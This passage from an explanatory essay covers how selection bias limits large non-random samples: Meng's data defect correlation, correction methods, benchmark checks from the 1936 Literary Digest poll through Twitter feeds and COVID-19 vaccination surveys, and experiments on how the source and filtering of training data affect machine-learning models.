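The newspaper cannot calculate its data defect correlation, ρ, from its own file. This is the correlation between replying and supporting the plan, so calculating it requires data on people who did not reply, and the file contains only people who did. If the newspaper could estimate ρ from the file, it could use the identity to calculate the error and subtract it.

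The same 100,000 answers could have come from a city where 55 per cent support the plan and everyone is equally likely to reply, or from one where 60 per cent support it and 9.2 per cent of supporters and 11.25 per cent of opponents replied. Without some assumption about the 900,000 adults who did not reply, the newspaper knows only that support lies between 5.5 and 95.5 per cent.

Looking for oddities in the data does not help either. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes two populations of test scores between 0 and 1. In one, the scores are spread evenly and nobody drops out. The other has more high scores, but high scorers drop out at exactly the rate needed to leave an even spread. Samples from the two are indistinguishable, yet 90 per cent of the first population scores below 0.9, compared with about 82 per cent of the second.

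The formal case for provenance is that an analyst can learn about ρ only from outside the sample, either from knowing how people came to be in it or from an independent figure for the population.

Sometimes the outside knowledge comes from an earlier dataset. After an election the true result is public, so an analyst can work backwards to the correlation, as Meng did for 2016. Chooi took the average correlation from the 2016 edition of the survey and used it to adjust the raw 2024 estimates of Trump's vote in each state. The typical error fell from 13 points to 5. This worked because Trump's supporters were under-represented to a similar degree both times, which nobody can check in advance. Chooi warns that a change in how the survey finds its respondents could make the adjustment fail.

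### Limits of the identity

Meng's identity applies to averages, including percentages, which are averages of 0s and 1s, and many other summaries. Meng left open how to define an equivalent for quantities such as a population's maximum. The identity does not apply directly to the associations that van Alten and colleagues found distorted in UK Biobank.

It also assumes that the recorded values are true. If some opponents tell the newspaper that they support the plan, ρ does not measure the resulting error. Critics raised both limitations when other statisticians used the identity to evaluate vaccination surveys. Meng left predictions about individuals to a separate paper because they raise a different problem. The more closely an analyst matches other people to one person, the fewer people there are to learn from.

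A dataset's data defect correlation depends on the variable being studied. The newspaper's poll may be badly skewed on traffic but nearly perfect on blood type, which has little to do with who answers polls about cars. Meng therefore insists that data quality always depends on the particular study, much as Chasalow and Levy said of the word "representative".

### Correcting a large sample from outside

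Suppose that the newspaper also asked people's ages, and that age explains the whole difference in response. Half the city's adults are under 40. Of these younger adults, 75 per cent support the plan and 12 per cent replied to the poll. Of the older adults, 25 per cent support the plan and 8 per cent replied. This gives 60,000 younger respondents, 45,000 of them in favour, and 40,000 older respondents, 10,000 of them in favour, which exactly matches the poll described above.

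If the newspaper knows from a census that the two age groups are the same size, it can weight them equally and average 75 and 25 to get 50, which is correct. Survey statisticians call this kind of adjustment to known totals *calibration*, and *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples* (2026) credits the idea to a 1992 paper by Deville and Särndal.

The newspaper could get the same result by discarding 20,000 younger respondents at random. That would leave 40,000 people in each group, and half of the remaining 80,000 would support the plan. Kim and Wang (2018) generalized this method in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* by drawing a subsample from the big dataset with probabilities proportional to the weights. Meng also recommends this kind of subsampling, arguing that in a large population the error depends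 far more on the data defect correlation than on the sample size.

Without a census, a small random sample can supply the missing totals. Suppose the newspaper draws 1,000 adults at random and asks only their age. This estimates the share of younger adults with a standard error of 1.6 points. The newspaper can then combine that share with the level of support in each age group among its 100,000 poll answers, which estimates overall support for the plan with a standard error of about 0.8 points. That is roughly as accurate as asking nearly 4,000 randomly chosen people about the plan itself.

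Researchers use a small survey to adjust a large biased sample when the survey lacks the measurement they want. Rafei, Flannagan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Big Data*, had records from sensors in the cars of volunteers in six American states. They used a national household travel survey to adjust the sample of volunteers to better represent the country's drivers. The survey asked about trips, but only the sensors recorded maximum speed and use of the brakes.

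The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, which Rafei and colleagues call *ignorability*, is that among people who are alike on the recorded characteristics, being in the data is unrelated to the value being measured. In the city example, this means a 30-year-old supporter is no more likely to reply than a 30-year-old opponent. If supporters of every age are keener to reply, weighting by age will leave some of the error in place, and researchers cannot detect it from the poll or the census. The second assumption, *positivity*, is that every kind of person has some chance of being in the data. If people without internet access could not take part, weighting cannot replace their answers. Drivers in Texas could not join the sensor study, so the correction relies on Texans driving like similar people in the six states.

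Kim and Wang describe a more direct way to learn about selection. If the large dataset consists of people who use a particular credit card, the analyst can ask respondents in a random survey of the population whether they use that card. The answers show how people in the large dataset differ from those outside it.

An analyst can make such corrections in two ways. One is to weight people by their estimated chances of being in the data, as van Alten and colleagues did. The other is to use the large dataset to predict the answer from the recorded characteristics, then apply the predictions to the population. *Doubly robust* methods combine the two, and come close to the truth in large samples if either model is right. Meng's 2022 paper explains this through the data defect correlation, which is zero if either of its two variables does not vary. Good weights even out the chances of being in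 the data, and good predictions leave only errors that are unrelated to being in the data.

Large differences between weights increase the error unless they also reduce the correlation, and small mistakes in an estimated chance of selection can produce enormous weights. Meng doubted in 2018 that weighting could ever bring the correlation in a large population down to the level of a random sample. The reference sample may not be random either, since people refuse surveys. Meng describes the probability sample as a theoretical notion that no real survey quite achieves.

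### Recent work on non-random samples

National statistical offices have a practical reason to want these methods, because fewer people respond to traditional surveys and each response costs more. Analysts can now apply the corrections with software such as the R package *nonprobsvy* (2025).

Much recent research aims to reduce the damage from choosing the wrong model. Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and non-probability survey data*, showed how to use machine learning for both models in a doubly robust method, so the analyst does not have to pick a formula in advance. *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation* uses neural networks for the same purpose. *Data integration using propensity score weighting under missing at random* (2026) builds weights that work if either model is right but, as its title indicates, still assumes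 that the recorded characteristics account for selection. A more flexible model makes better use of age, sex and income when both samples contain them, but it cannot make up for a characteristic that nobody recorded.

Survey statisticians disagree about how much this matters. In a debate in the International Association of Survey Statisticians' *The Survey Statistician* (2026), Changbao Wu argued that samples with unknown chances of selection are an indispensable part of the future of surveys. Li-Chun Zhang argued against relying on them, particularly web panels. Zhang welcomed administrative registers and transaction records if statisticians combine them with other sources, including random surveys. Wu's approach also needs other sources, since Wu called reliable information about the target population the most crucial ingredient of any defensible analysis.

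Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They treated about 1.5 million Californian census survey records as a complete population, so they knew the true share of people with means-tested public health coverage in each of 281 areas. To estimate those shares, they repeatedly drew a random sample of about 7,300 people and a biased one of about 74,000. Selection into the biased sample depended mainly on income, but the correction methods could use only age, sex and race.

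They set the bias at three levels, based on errors that earlier research had found in opt-in panels. The raw sample was wrong by 3 points at the mildest level, 6 at the typical level and 19 at the most extreme. The 74,000 records had effective sample sizes of about 255, 64 and 7, respectively.

With mild bias, most methods that adjusted for age, sex and race had a third to a half of the mean squared error of a model using the random sample alone. With typical bias they did about as well as that model, so the 74,000 extra records added little. With extreme bias their mean squared error was nine or ten times that model's, and their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value at most 3 per cent of the time.

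The most accurate method at all three levels of bias used a random sample whose members had also been asked about health coverage, so it could estimate directly how coverage affected a person's chance of being in the biased sample. The large sample was still useful because it added local detail, while the random sample had only about 26 people per area. Another method started from the random sample and gave the large one less influence the more the two differed. The large sample improved its accuracy when the bias was mild or typical, and when the bias was extreme the method did no worse than the model that did not use the large sample. Kawano and colleagues recommend methods of this type when the random sample lacks the outcome being estimated and the quality of the large one is in doubt, because analysts are unlikely to know which of the three levels of bias they face.

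## Large samples checked against known figures

Analysts who work with a biased sample sometimes find out how large its error was, and the best-known case is ninety years old. They can check the sample against an election result or a health agency's count of vaccinations, or a company may let them compare part of its data with the whole.

### The Literary Digest poll

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, posted mock presidential ballots to about ten million people. It took most of the names from telephone directories and registers of car owners. About 2.4 million people replied, and most preferred the Republican, Alf Landon, to the sitting Democratic president, Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine published the counts in *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936), describing them as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted".

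In the Literary Digest's 1936 poll, Roosevelt had 42.9 per cent of the replies for the two main candidates, but he won 62.5 per cent of the votes cast for them. The 19.6-point error is about as large as the typical error of a random sample of six voters.

The editors trusted their method because it had picked the winner at every election since 1916. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, examined the magazine's polls state by state and found that on average it had overstated the Republican share by about 5 points in 1924, 7 in 1928, almost nothing in 1932 and 17 in 1936. Republicans won easily in 1924 and 1928, so the error did not change the predicted winner, and a reader who checked only who had won would have missed it. The editors could have corrected some of the 1936 error, because they had figures on how their respondents had voted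 in 1932. Weighting the replies to match the real result of that election would have put Roosevelt ahead, although his share would still have been far too low.

Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, estimated that the mailing list accounted for 5.9 points of the poll's error and the difference between people who replied and people who did not accounted for 13.7. Textbooks usually blame the list, on the grounds that people with telephones and cars during the Depression were rich and Republican. Lusinchi used a Gallup poll from May 1937, whose interviewers had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had returned it. Among owners of telephones or cars, 53.9 per cent had voted for Roosevelt. Lusinchi estimated that Roosevelt would have had 56.6 per cent if everyone on the list had replied. Nearly a third of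 the Landon supporters who received a ballot returned it, compared with about a fifth of the Roosevelt supporters.

The split between the effects of the list and of non-response is uncertain. Gallup's interviewers chose people to fill quotas, and 64 per cent of those who remembered receiving a ballot said they had returned it, when the true figure was 24 per cent. Lusinchi had to weight the answers heavily and apply the correction he had worked out for people who had replied to those who had not. Peverill Squire, who analysed the same poll in 1988, roughly attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. Both agree that a full return would have predicted Roosevelt's victory. Better evidence on non-response comes from one city, Cedar Rapids in Iowa, where a student, Don Cahalan, interviewed a random sample of 693 people from the magazine's telephone list. Landon's supporters there were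 twice as likely as Roosevelt's to have returned the ballot.

George Gallup showed at the time how little the size of the *Digest* poll had contributed to its result. According to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*, he surveyed 3,000 people to predict what the magazine would report. He predicted 44 per cent for Roosevelt, and the *Digest* reported 43.

### Twitter's free feeds

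Researchers with access to the firehose, Twitter's full stream, soon checked the free streams that boyd and Crawford had questioned. Twitter offered two of these, each through an API, a channel that lets programs request data. The Sample API carried about 1 per cent of all public tweets. The Streaming API returned tweets that matched a researcher's search terms, and left some out only when the matches exceeded 1 per cent of all Twitter traffic.

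Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, compared Twitter's free Streaming API with the firehose, the full feed of public tweets. They ran the same search terms, mostly about Syria, on both for 28 days from 14 December 2011. They collected 528,592 tweets from the free feed and 1,280,344 from the firehose. On an average day the free feed held 43.5 per cent of the matching tweets. Its share fell when more people were tweeting about Syria, which is when a researcher studying the conflict would most want accurate data.

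A smaller collection differs from a larger one by chance alone. To see how much difference chance would explain in the hashtags and topics, they also drew 100 random samples of the free feed's size from the firehose, and the results varied with the question.

- **Popular hashtags.** The free feed ranked long lists of hashtags about as well as the random samples did. For the top ten, the random samples came very close to the true order, while the free feed sometimes put the hashtags in something like the reverse order.
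- **Topics.** They ran software that sorts words into topics on both collections. On four of five days the topics from the free feed lay further from the true ones than chance would explain, although the distances were small.
- **Influential users.** The free feed identified on average about four of the ten most retweeted users on a given day, and on some days none. It found 53 of the top 100 on an average day, and 73 when they pooled all 28 days.
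- **Locations.** The free feed contained 90 per cent of the tweets that carried a location, apparently because the search itself had specified an area on the map. Outside that area it contained 39 per cent, and it overstated North America's share by five points.

The percentages come from one subject in one month, so they may not carry over to other searches. The comparison with random samples matters more, because it showed that Twitter's selection made the sample worse than the loss of tweets alone would have.

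Few researchers could pay for the firehose, Twitter's full stream, so Morstatter, Pfeffer and Liu (2014), in *When is it Biased?*, tested the free Streaming API against the Sample API instead. They first compared the Sample API with the full stream for four hours on 30 August 2013 and found that it ranked hashtags about Syria much as random samples would. They then resampled the Sample API's tweets 100 times to find how much a hashtag's hourly count would vary by chance, and flagged any hour in which the Streaming API fell more than three standard deviations outside that range. For #believemovie on 5 August 2013, the Streaming API had understated a surge in the morning and overstated later ones. The test fails for rare hashtags, because a 1 per cent sample may contain no tweets about them.

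The 1 per cent sample used for comparison could itself be manipulated. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter (2018), in *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API*, found that Twitter chose tweets for the sample solely by the millisecond at which they reached its servers. People typing on phones cannot control the millisecond, so for most users selection is close to random, but a program can time its posts. The team's own summary, BioMed Central's *Twitter's tampered samples* (2019), reports that they could raise a tweet's chance of selection from 1 per cent to 80 per cent. A hundred sampled tweets on a subject would normally suggest that people had posted about 10,000, but 125 well-timed tweets could produce the same result. During the 2016 presidential campaign, one hundred accounts were enough to distort how the sample represented the hashtag #trump.

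Automated accounts can distort the sample without anyone intending it. When the team had a program post every 42 seconds for several hours, nearly all its tweets arrived within the same narrow range of milliseconds and none entered the sample. Another automated account on a regular timer could just as easily post inside the sampled window repeatedly. The team concluded that researchers should not treat the samples as random, which Twitter could have explained in a sentence of documentation. This also makes the 2014 test less reliable wherever automated accounts are common.

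*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) describes the company's interface for academics, which by then let them search the whole archive. Searching the archive avoided the problem of live sampling but could not return tweets that users had since deleted or protected. Researchers also depended on the company's willingness to keep offering the service.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated flu levels from what people typed into Google's search engine. It is the standard example of big data going wrong, largely because of *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 article in *Science* by David Lazer and colleagues. In the article's central comparison, Google's estimate of influenza-like illness in February 2013 was more than twice that of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency.

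That is a large miss, but one month's figure is not enough to identify the cause. People may search for flu symptoms because they are ill or because they are worried, so even a complete record of searches could mislead. Search data can still be useful. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University used search volumes alongside doctors' reports of flu-like illness, which its forecasters could check the searches against. Its forecasts were among the most accurate in the CDC's annual forecasting contests.

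### The 2016 presidential election

Meng's estimate of about −0.005 for the data defect correlation of Donald Trump's vote comes from the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. Meng took the 35,829 respondents whom the organisers could confirm as voters from public records, left their answers unweighted, and compared each state's figures with the official result. The survey understated Trump's share everywhere except Washington, D.C. Across the states, his correlations centred on −0.005, while Hillary Clinton's, calculated from the same respondents, scattered around zero. The usual 95 per cent interval contained Clinton's true share in 26 of 51 contests (the fifty states and the capital) and Trump's in three.

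People often repeat another figure from this work, that 2.3 million respondents were worth only about 400. **This is a calculation, and no such survey took place.** Meng guessed that all the polls of the final weeks, if somebody pooled them, might hold the opinions of up to 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He then worked out what so many answers would be worth if Trump's supporters were as reluctant to answer as they had been in the Congressional study. Nobody pooled the polls or measured the correlation of the pool. (The *Digest*, by coincidence, really did count about 2.3 million ballots for its two main candidates.)

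The result depends on the assumptions. If the target population is the 137 million people who voted instead of the 232 million who could have, the same gap in response makes the pool equivalent to a random sample of 1,156 people. If the gap were ten times smaller, the pool would be equivalent to a random sample of 40,000 eligible voters, with a margin of error of half a point, about eight times the margin the raw count implies. Pollsters also weight their answers, and the −0.005 describes unweighted ones. Meng's measurement is good evidence that a correlation this small occurs in practice, but the effective sample size of the country's polls combined is much less certain.

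### Vaccination in the United States

A better test was possible in 2021, because the CDC was counting COVID-19 vaccine doses while several large surveys asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys of adults with the CDC's count of first doses.

The Delphi Group and Facebook ran the largest survey. Each day Facebook invited a random sample of its active users, and about 250,000 people responded each week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 responses per round from households for which the bureau had an email address or mobile number, about 81 per cent of those on its address list. The smallest survey, by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos, had about 1,000 responses per round. Ipsos had recruited its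 panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had neither.

By mid-May 2021 the Facebook survey overstated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, the Census survey by 14, and the Axios–Ipsos panel by 4.2. Because the CDC's count might have been wrong, Bradley and colleagues repeated the comparison assuming it was 5 per cent too high or too low. The overstatement then ranged from 14 to 20 points for the Facebook survey, 11 to 17 for the Census survey, and 1 to 7 for the panel, and the order of the three stayed the same. The panel's 95 per cent intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC's figure. In April its 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size below 10.

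The surveys' designs partly explain these errors. Facebook's weights covered age and gender but not education or race, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 points. They were also less likely to be vaccinated. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau weighted for both race and education and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in May. Bradley and colleagues suspected that political allegiance and rural residence played a part, but neither large survey recorded political allegiance or weighted by location within a state.

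"Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake" separates the effects of recruitment and weighting by weighting a March round of the Axios–Ipsos panel only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey was. The panel's error grew by about one percentage point, to two, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of the panel's advantage had therefore come from how Ipsos recruited its members. Its small size did not explain its accuracy, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the paper examines also missed the CDC's figure.

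### The designers' reply

Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani of the Delphi Group responded in *Big data, big problems* (2021) to an earlier draft of the study, which had put the effective sample size at 20. They accepted that their survey overstated vaccination and that size does not guarantee accuracy, but objected that the critics had judged it on a task it was not designed for. They wanted to detect sudden rises in symptoms in each county within days, which requires tens of thousands of responses daily. A constant error does not interfere with detecting such rises. For much of the pandemic, the share of respondents who knew somebody ill nearby closely tracked official case counts.

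They also asked how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination as accurately as their survey had. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people on 27 March, almost the survey's worst date, and from about 15,000 to more than 70,000 in other weeks. Those figures are well short of 250,000, so the survey did lose much of its information to bias, but a sample of 20 people could not rank fifty states at all. Bradley and colleagues fairly answered part of this by pointing out that Delphi had itself published national vaccination estimates.

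Reinhart and Tibshirani showed that the data defect correlation can rise when nobody's willingness to answer has changed, so the rise that Bradley and colleagues saw through the spring does not by itself show that the Facebook sample was getting worse. In their example the population consists of two equal groups, and the second group is a quarter as likely to answer the survey and half as likely to accept the vaccine. Suppose that early on 20 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second have had it. The true rate is 15 per cent and the survey estimate is 18. Later the figures are 80 and 40, the true rate is 60, and the survey estimate is 72. The error has grown from 3 points to 12 and the correlation has nearly tripled, although the same people answered both times.

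Their example also counts against one of their recommendations. Delphi's partners had advised analysts to concentrate on change over time, because errors would probably stay constant and cancel out. In the example, the true rate rises by 45 points but the survey shows a rise of 54. Even when people's tendency not to answer stays the same, the error stays constant only if the groups change by the same amount.

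Their last objection was that a correlation calculated from survey results combines every kind of error, including untruthful answers, in one number. They imagined a perfectly random sample in which a frightening interviewer gets everybody to claim to be vaccinated. The correlation would be large even with no selection bias. In another example, only vaccinated people reply and half of them misread the question, so the survey gives the correct figure of 50 per cent and a correlation near zero. Bradley and colleagues had acknowledged that the number becomes a general index of quality in such cases.

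This matters here because the questions differed. The two large surveys asked people directly whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine. Axios–Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, and included "Yes, I have received the vaccine" among the answers. An unvaccinated person may find it easier to mention a vaccinated relative than to say no. Reinhart and Tibshirani offered the difference in wording only as one possible reason for some of the gap between the surveys, and nobody had put both questions to the same people.

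### Levels and changes, in America and India

In a later study, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024), Yang, Dempsey and colleagues measured how much the choice of question matters. They compared the Indian edition of the Facebook survey and a probability-sampled telephone survey by the polling organisation CVoter with the Indian government's vaccination records from May to September 2021. They also compared the results with American ones from a period of similar vaccination coverage.

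| Survey | Typical number of answers | Average error | Median effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Facebook | 250,000 a week | 11.6 points | 15 |
| United States, Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 1.4 points | 859 |
| India, Facebook | 25,000 a week | 36.8 points | 2 |
| India, CVoter | 2,700 a week | 14.3 points | 9 |

About 40 per cent of Indian adults used Facebook actively, against 87 per cent of Americans. Men are 52 per cent of Indian adults but made up 84 per cent of the Indian respondents, and 66 per cent after weighting. About three-quarters of the Indian respondents had a college education, against 13 per cent of the population. Even so, the median data defect correlation was smaller in India than in the United States, at 0.0040 against 0.0079. The error was still larger in India because the survey reached a much smaller share of a much larger population.

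The telephone survey shows that random selection does not guarantee an accurate result. After weighting, CVoter's sample matched the census closely on age, gender, education and rural residence, but its estimate was still off by 14 points. Yang and colleagues think that people who declined to take part differed from those who did in ways those four characteristics did not capture. Gini and Galvani had a similar problem when they matched their Italian districts on seven averages.

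The team then estimated how many more people had been vaccinated than a week earlier, instead of the total. The median effective sample size rose from 15 to 10,113 for the American Facebook survey and from 2 to 1,922 for the Indian one. The typical American error was 0.7 percentage points, while the true rate rose by about three and a half points a week. This overstatement of roughly a fifth supports Bradley and colleagues' complaint that the survey exaggerated the pace of vaccination. But a random sample of 1,000 people a week would typically misjudge the weekly change by about two points through chance alone, so the Facebook survey was better for measuring that change, as its designers had said.

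Estimates of the gaps between groups were of intermediate accuracy. The Facebook survey correctly showed that American women were more likely than men to have had the vaccine, but its median gap was 5 points, compared with 7 in the CDC's data. The effective sample size for this comparison was about 2,000.

### Where no benchmark exists

Every comparison so far needed a known figure, and such figures are rare. Elections and vaccination registers provide them, and Twitter's firehose provided one to people who could pay. Researchers mostly run surveys because no such figure exists. No register records vaccine hesitancy, for example. Yang and colleagues used vaccination records to improve the Facebook survey's estimate of hesitancy, and the effective sample size appeared to rise from 13 to 7,896. Without a known figure, though, they had to judge the improvement against estimates from the Axios–Ipsos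 panel, which is itself a survey.

Bradley and colleagues argue that a survey known to be biased on one matter can no longer be assumed to be representative on others, and that researchers who use it for those need a separate reason to trust it. That seems right, and a check against other data can provide one. Before researchers used the Facebook survey to study COVID-19 in schools, they compared its answers about schooling with two datasets that drew on school districts directly, and found good agreement.

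Researchers cannot test a survey against a benchmark they have used to correct it. From June 2021 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC weighted their COVID-19 surveys to the CDC's vaccination count, so the surveys' error on vaccination became zero by design. Comparing the two figures could then no longer show whether the surveys' other answers were sound.

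## Experiments on whether more training data makes up for a skewed source

A skewed sample that would bias a survey average can still train an accurate model, because the model predicts each case separately. Suppose a program learns to price second-hand cars from a million sales, 95 per cent of them in cities. The average price in its data would be a poor estimate of the national average. But if the program takes account of each car's age, mileage and location, the 50,000 rural sales may be enough for it to price rural cars about as accurately as city ones.

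A skew toward city sales matters if the program has to price a kind of vehicle that its data hardly include, such as a pickup that few people in cities buy. It also matters if cars with the same recorded details sell for different prices in the city and the country. If rural cars wear out faster and the data leave out location, the city sales will make the program's rural price estimates too high, and another million city sales would raise them further.

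Meng's identity describes averages, so it does not give the size of these errors. Researchers measure them by training models on deliberately altered datasets.

### Varying size and source separately

More data usually lowers error. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) describes a model trained first on unlabelled head scans and then to detect diseases. Detection improved as the share of scans used in the first stage rose from 10 to 30 to 100 per cent, although on one test set nearly all the gain came in the last step. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, point out that most such results rest on the assumption that the extra data come from the same source as the cases the model will be used on.

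Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, separated the number of examples from a group from the total number of examples. They modelled a program's error on a group as

error ≈ a/m^p + b/n^q + c

where m is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total from all groups, and c is the error that remains however much data there is. The other quantities come from experiments. If b is close to zero, examples from other groups do nothing for this one.

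Rolf and colleagues took five datasets, split each into two groups, and varied the groups' shares while keeping the total number of examples fixed. In one dataset, a program had to decide whether the animal or vehicle in a picture moves by air or on land. Results for each group depended on the number of examples from that group, and the total had almost no effect. With skin lesions, photographs of patients under 55 did little to improve results for older patients, but photographs of older patients improved results for younger ones. The total mattered more with book reviews, online courses and census incomes. Rolf and colleagues warn that their estimates of the individual parameters are unstable.

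In most of these datasets, the average error barely changed across a wide range of group mixes, while each group's error could change considerably. A developer who looked only at the average could easily miss these changes.

The formula also implies that a training set should over-represent small groups, even if the only goal is a low average error, because the first examples from a group reduce its error more than later ones do. If two groups are equally hard to learn and p is one half, roughly its value for the pictures, a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population should supply about 19 per cent of the examples. Giving extra weight to a group's existing examples helped most when the group was very scarce, but it helped less than collecting a better mix.

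Rolf and colleagues also found a case where removing training data improved results. Their skin images came from several studies, and the largest, called SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of harmless lesions. Leaving SONIC out raised the program's AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a harmless one. This test required a record of which study each image came from.

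Shen and colleagues studied what happens when a hospital that has used all its own records adds records from other hospitals. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training records from each. Adding hospital 443's records raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. At hospital 199, a simple model that used only local records scored 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding the same number of records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

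To measure similarity, the researchers trained a second program to tell two hospitals' records apart. The harder this was, the better a model trained at one hospital tended to work at the other, although the correlation was only 0.3. Differences in patients' age, sex and race, or in death rates, did not reliably predict how well a model would work at the other hospital, so these differences would have been a poor guide to which hospital's records to add.

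The changes at hospital 199 were small, and each test set had only 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died. Results for subgroups varied widely because of these small numbers. The type of model also mattered, since a neural network at hospital 443 improved slightly even when data from the least similar hospitals was added.

Similar trade-offs appear with millions of images. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, on data from six web sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the picture agency Shutterstock. They tested each version on ordinary photographs and on harder variants, such as sketches of the same kinds of object. They then compared its score on the variants with the score predicted from its performance on ordinary photographs. Earlier research had found that the size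 of the training set rarely affects this measure of robustness, which makes it useful for comparing sources.

No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on Reddit did best on objects photographed from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. A model trained on 15 million pairs, split evenly between Flickr and LAION (a dataset gathered from pages across the web), was less robust than one trained on the same number from the better source alone and more robust than one trained on the worse. Training on all 30 million pairs from both sources gave the same in-between result, so doubling the data did not make up for including the worse source.

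### When a group's share matters

Later experiments found that a group's share of the data sometimes makes no difference. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, made 11 versions of each training set, all the same size, in which one group's share ran from zero to 100 per cent. They used these to fine-tune models, which means training an already trained model further for a task. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

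How differently the model represented the two groups internally predicted which groups would be affected, while common explanations, such as a group being rare in the original training data, did not. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sorts red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. Changing the share of red digits had almost no effect, because colour has nothing to do with whether a digit is odd or even. Leaving out the digits under 5 sharply reduced accuracy on those digits, because the program has to recognise their shapes.

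Alloula and colleagues then tried this on two large radiology models. Balancing the data by type of X-ray procedure or camera position raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. The starting models had usually already seen some data from every group. When they trained models from scratch, the effects were up to ten times stronger. They warn that people might misuse the findings to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups, and that a coarse split such as white and non-white can hide differences within each group.

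### Filtering and the case for keeping everything

Developers of language models usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter out most of it as low quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether this filtering is necessary. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 per cent of it. They then trained models of many sizes until the results stopped improving or they reached the limit of their computing power.

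Small models did better with most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, eventually did best with the unfiltered sample. When Mohri and colleagues added junk to the data, strings of random letters did little harm to large models, and extra web pages with scrambled word order improved them. "France" and "Paris" still occur together on a scrambled page.

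Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on the unfiltered text would overtake training on text selected by one standard filter only at about 10^30 operations. That is some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs as of 2025.

Filtering text still helps when training uses less computation. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens beat models trained on the same number of randomly chosen tokens across eight common tests. For German, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that a model with 350 million parameters, trained repeatedly on a small selection of good text, gave better answers than a model three times its size trained on randomly chosen text. Datasets that combine images and text may be different, since *FineVision* (2025) found that filtering one by quality scores generally did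 not beat using all of it.

Mohri and colleagues have good evidence that a large model can cope with bad data, but they did not test a skewed source. Both the filtered and the unfiltered text came from Common Crawl, so neither included people who write little online. They measured average performance on English web pages, educational text and computer-generated text, not performance for particular groups. They also expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if its training data often enough gives the capital as Copenhagen. In the car example, the city sales mislead the program about rural prices in the same way, although every city price is correct.

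### Broader data for poorly covered groups

Filters can also make a skew worse. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites an earlier finding that the quality filter for the language model GPT-3 was more likely to pass text from wealthier, larger and more urban schools.

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured how keeping only English captions affects models that match pictures with captions. They trained some models only on pictures with English captions, as is common, and others on pictures from around the world, with the captions translated into English. Every model trained on 10 billion pairs, so any difference came from the breadth of the data, not the amount of training.

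In one test, the models had to name household objects in photographs from 63 countries. The English-only models were right 29.9 per cent of the time for the poorest households and 62.4 per cent for the richest. Training on global data cut that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, and the share of world landmarks the models recognised rose from 43.8 to 49.5 per cent. But on ImageNet, a standard test made up mostly of Western pictures, accuracy fell from 70.4 to 68.2 per cent, so a developer who relied on that test would have chosen the English data. Models trained first on global data and then briefly on English data matched or beat the English-only models on the standard tests and kept an advantage on the others.

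Data about one group can also improve a model's results for another. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 experiments with text in more than 400 languages. They trained models on two languages at once and measured how the second affected performance in the first. English was among the five most helpful second languages for 19 of 30 languages, and related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other. Models did worse in Urdu and Pashto with every second language tested. Adding more languages made models worse at each one on average, but the loss was smaller in larger models, so a developer who can afford a larger model has less reason to leave small languages out.

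### From experiments to deployed models

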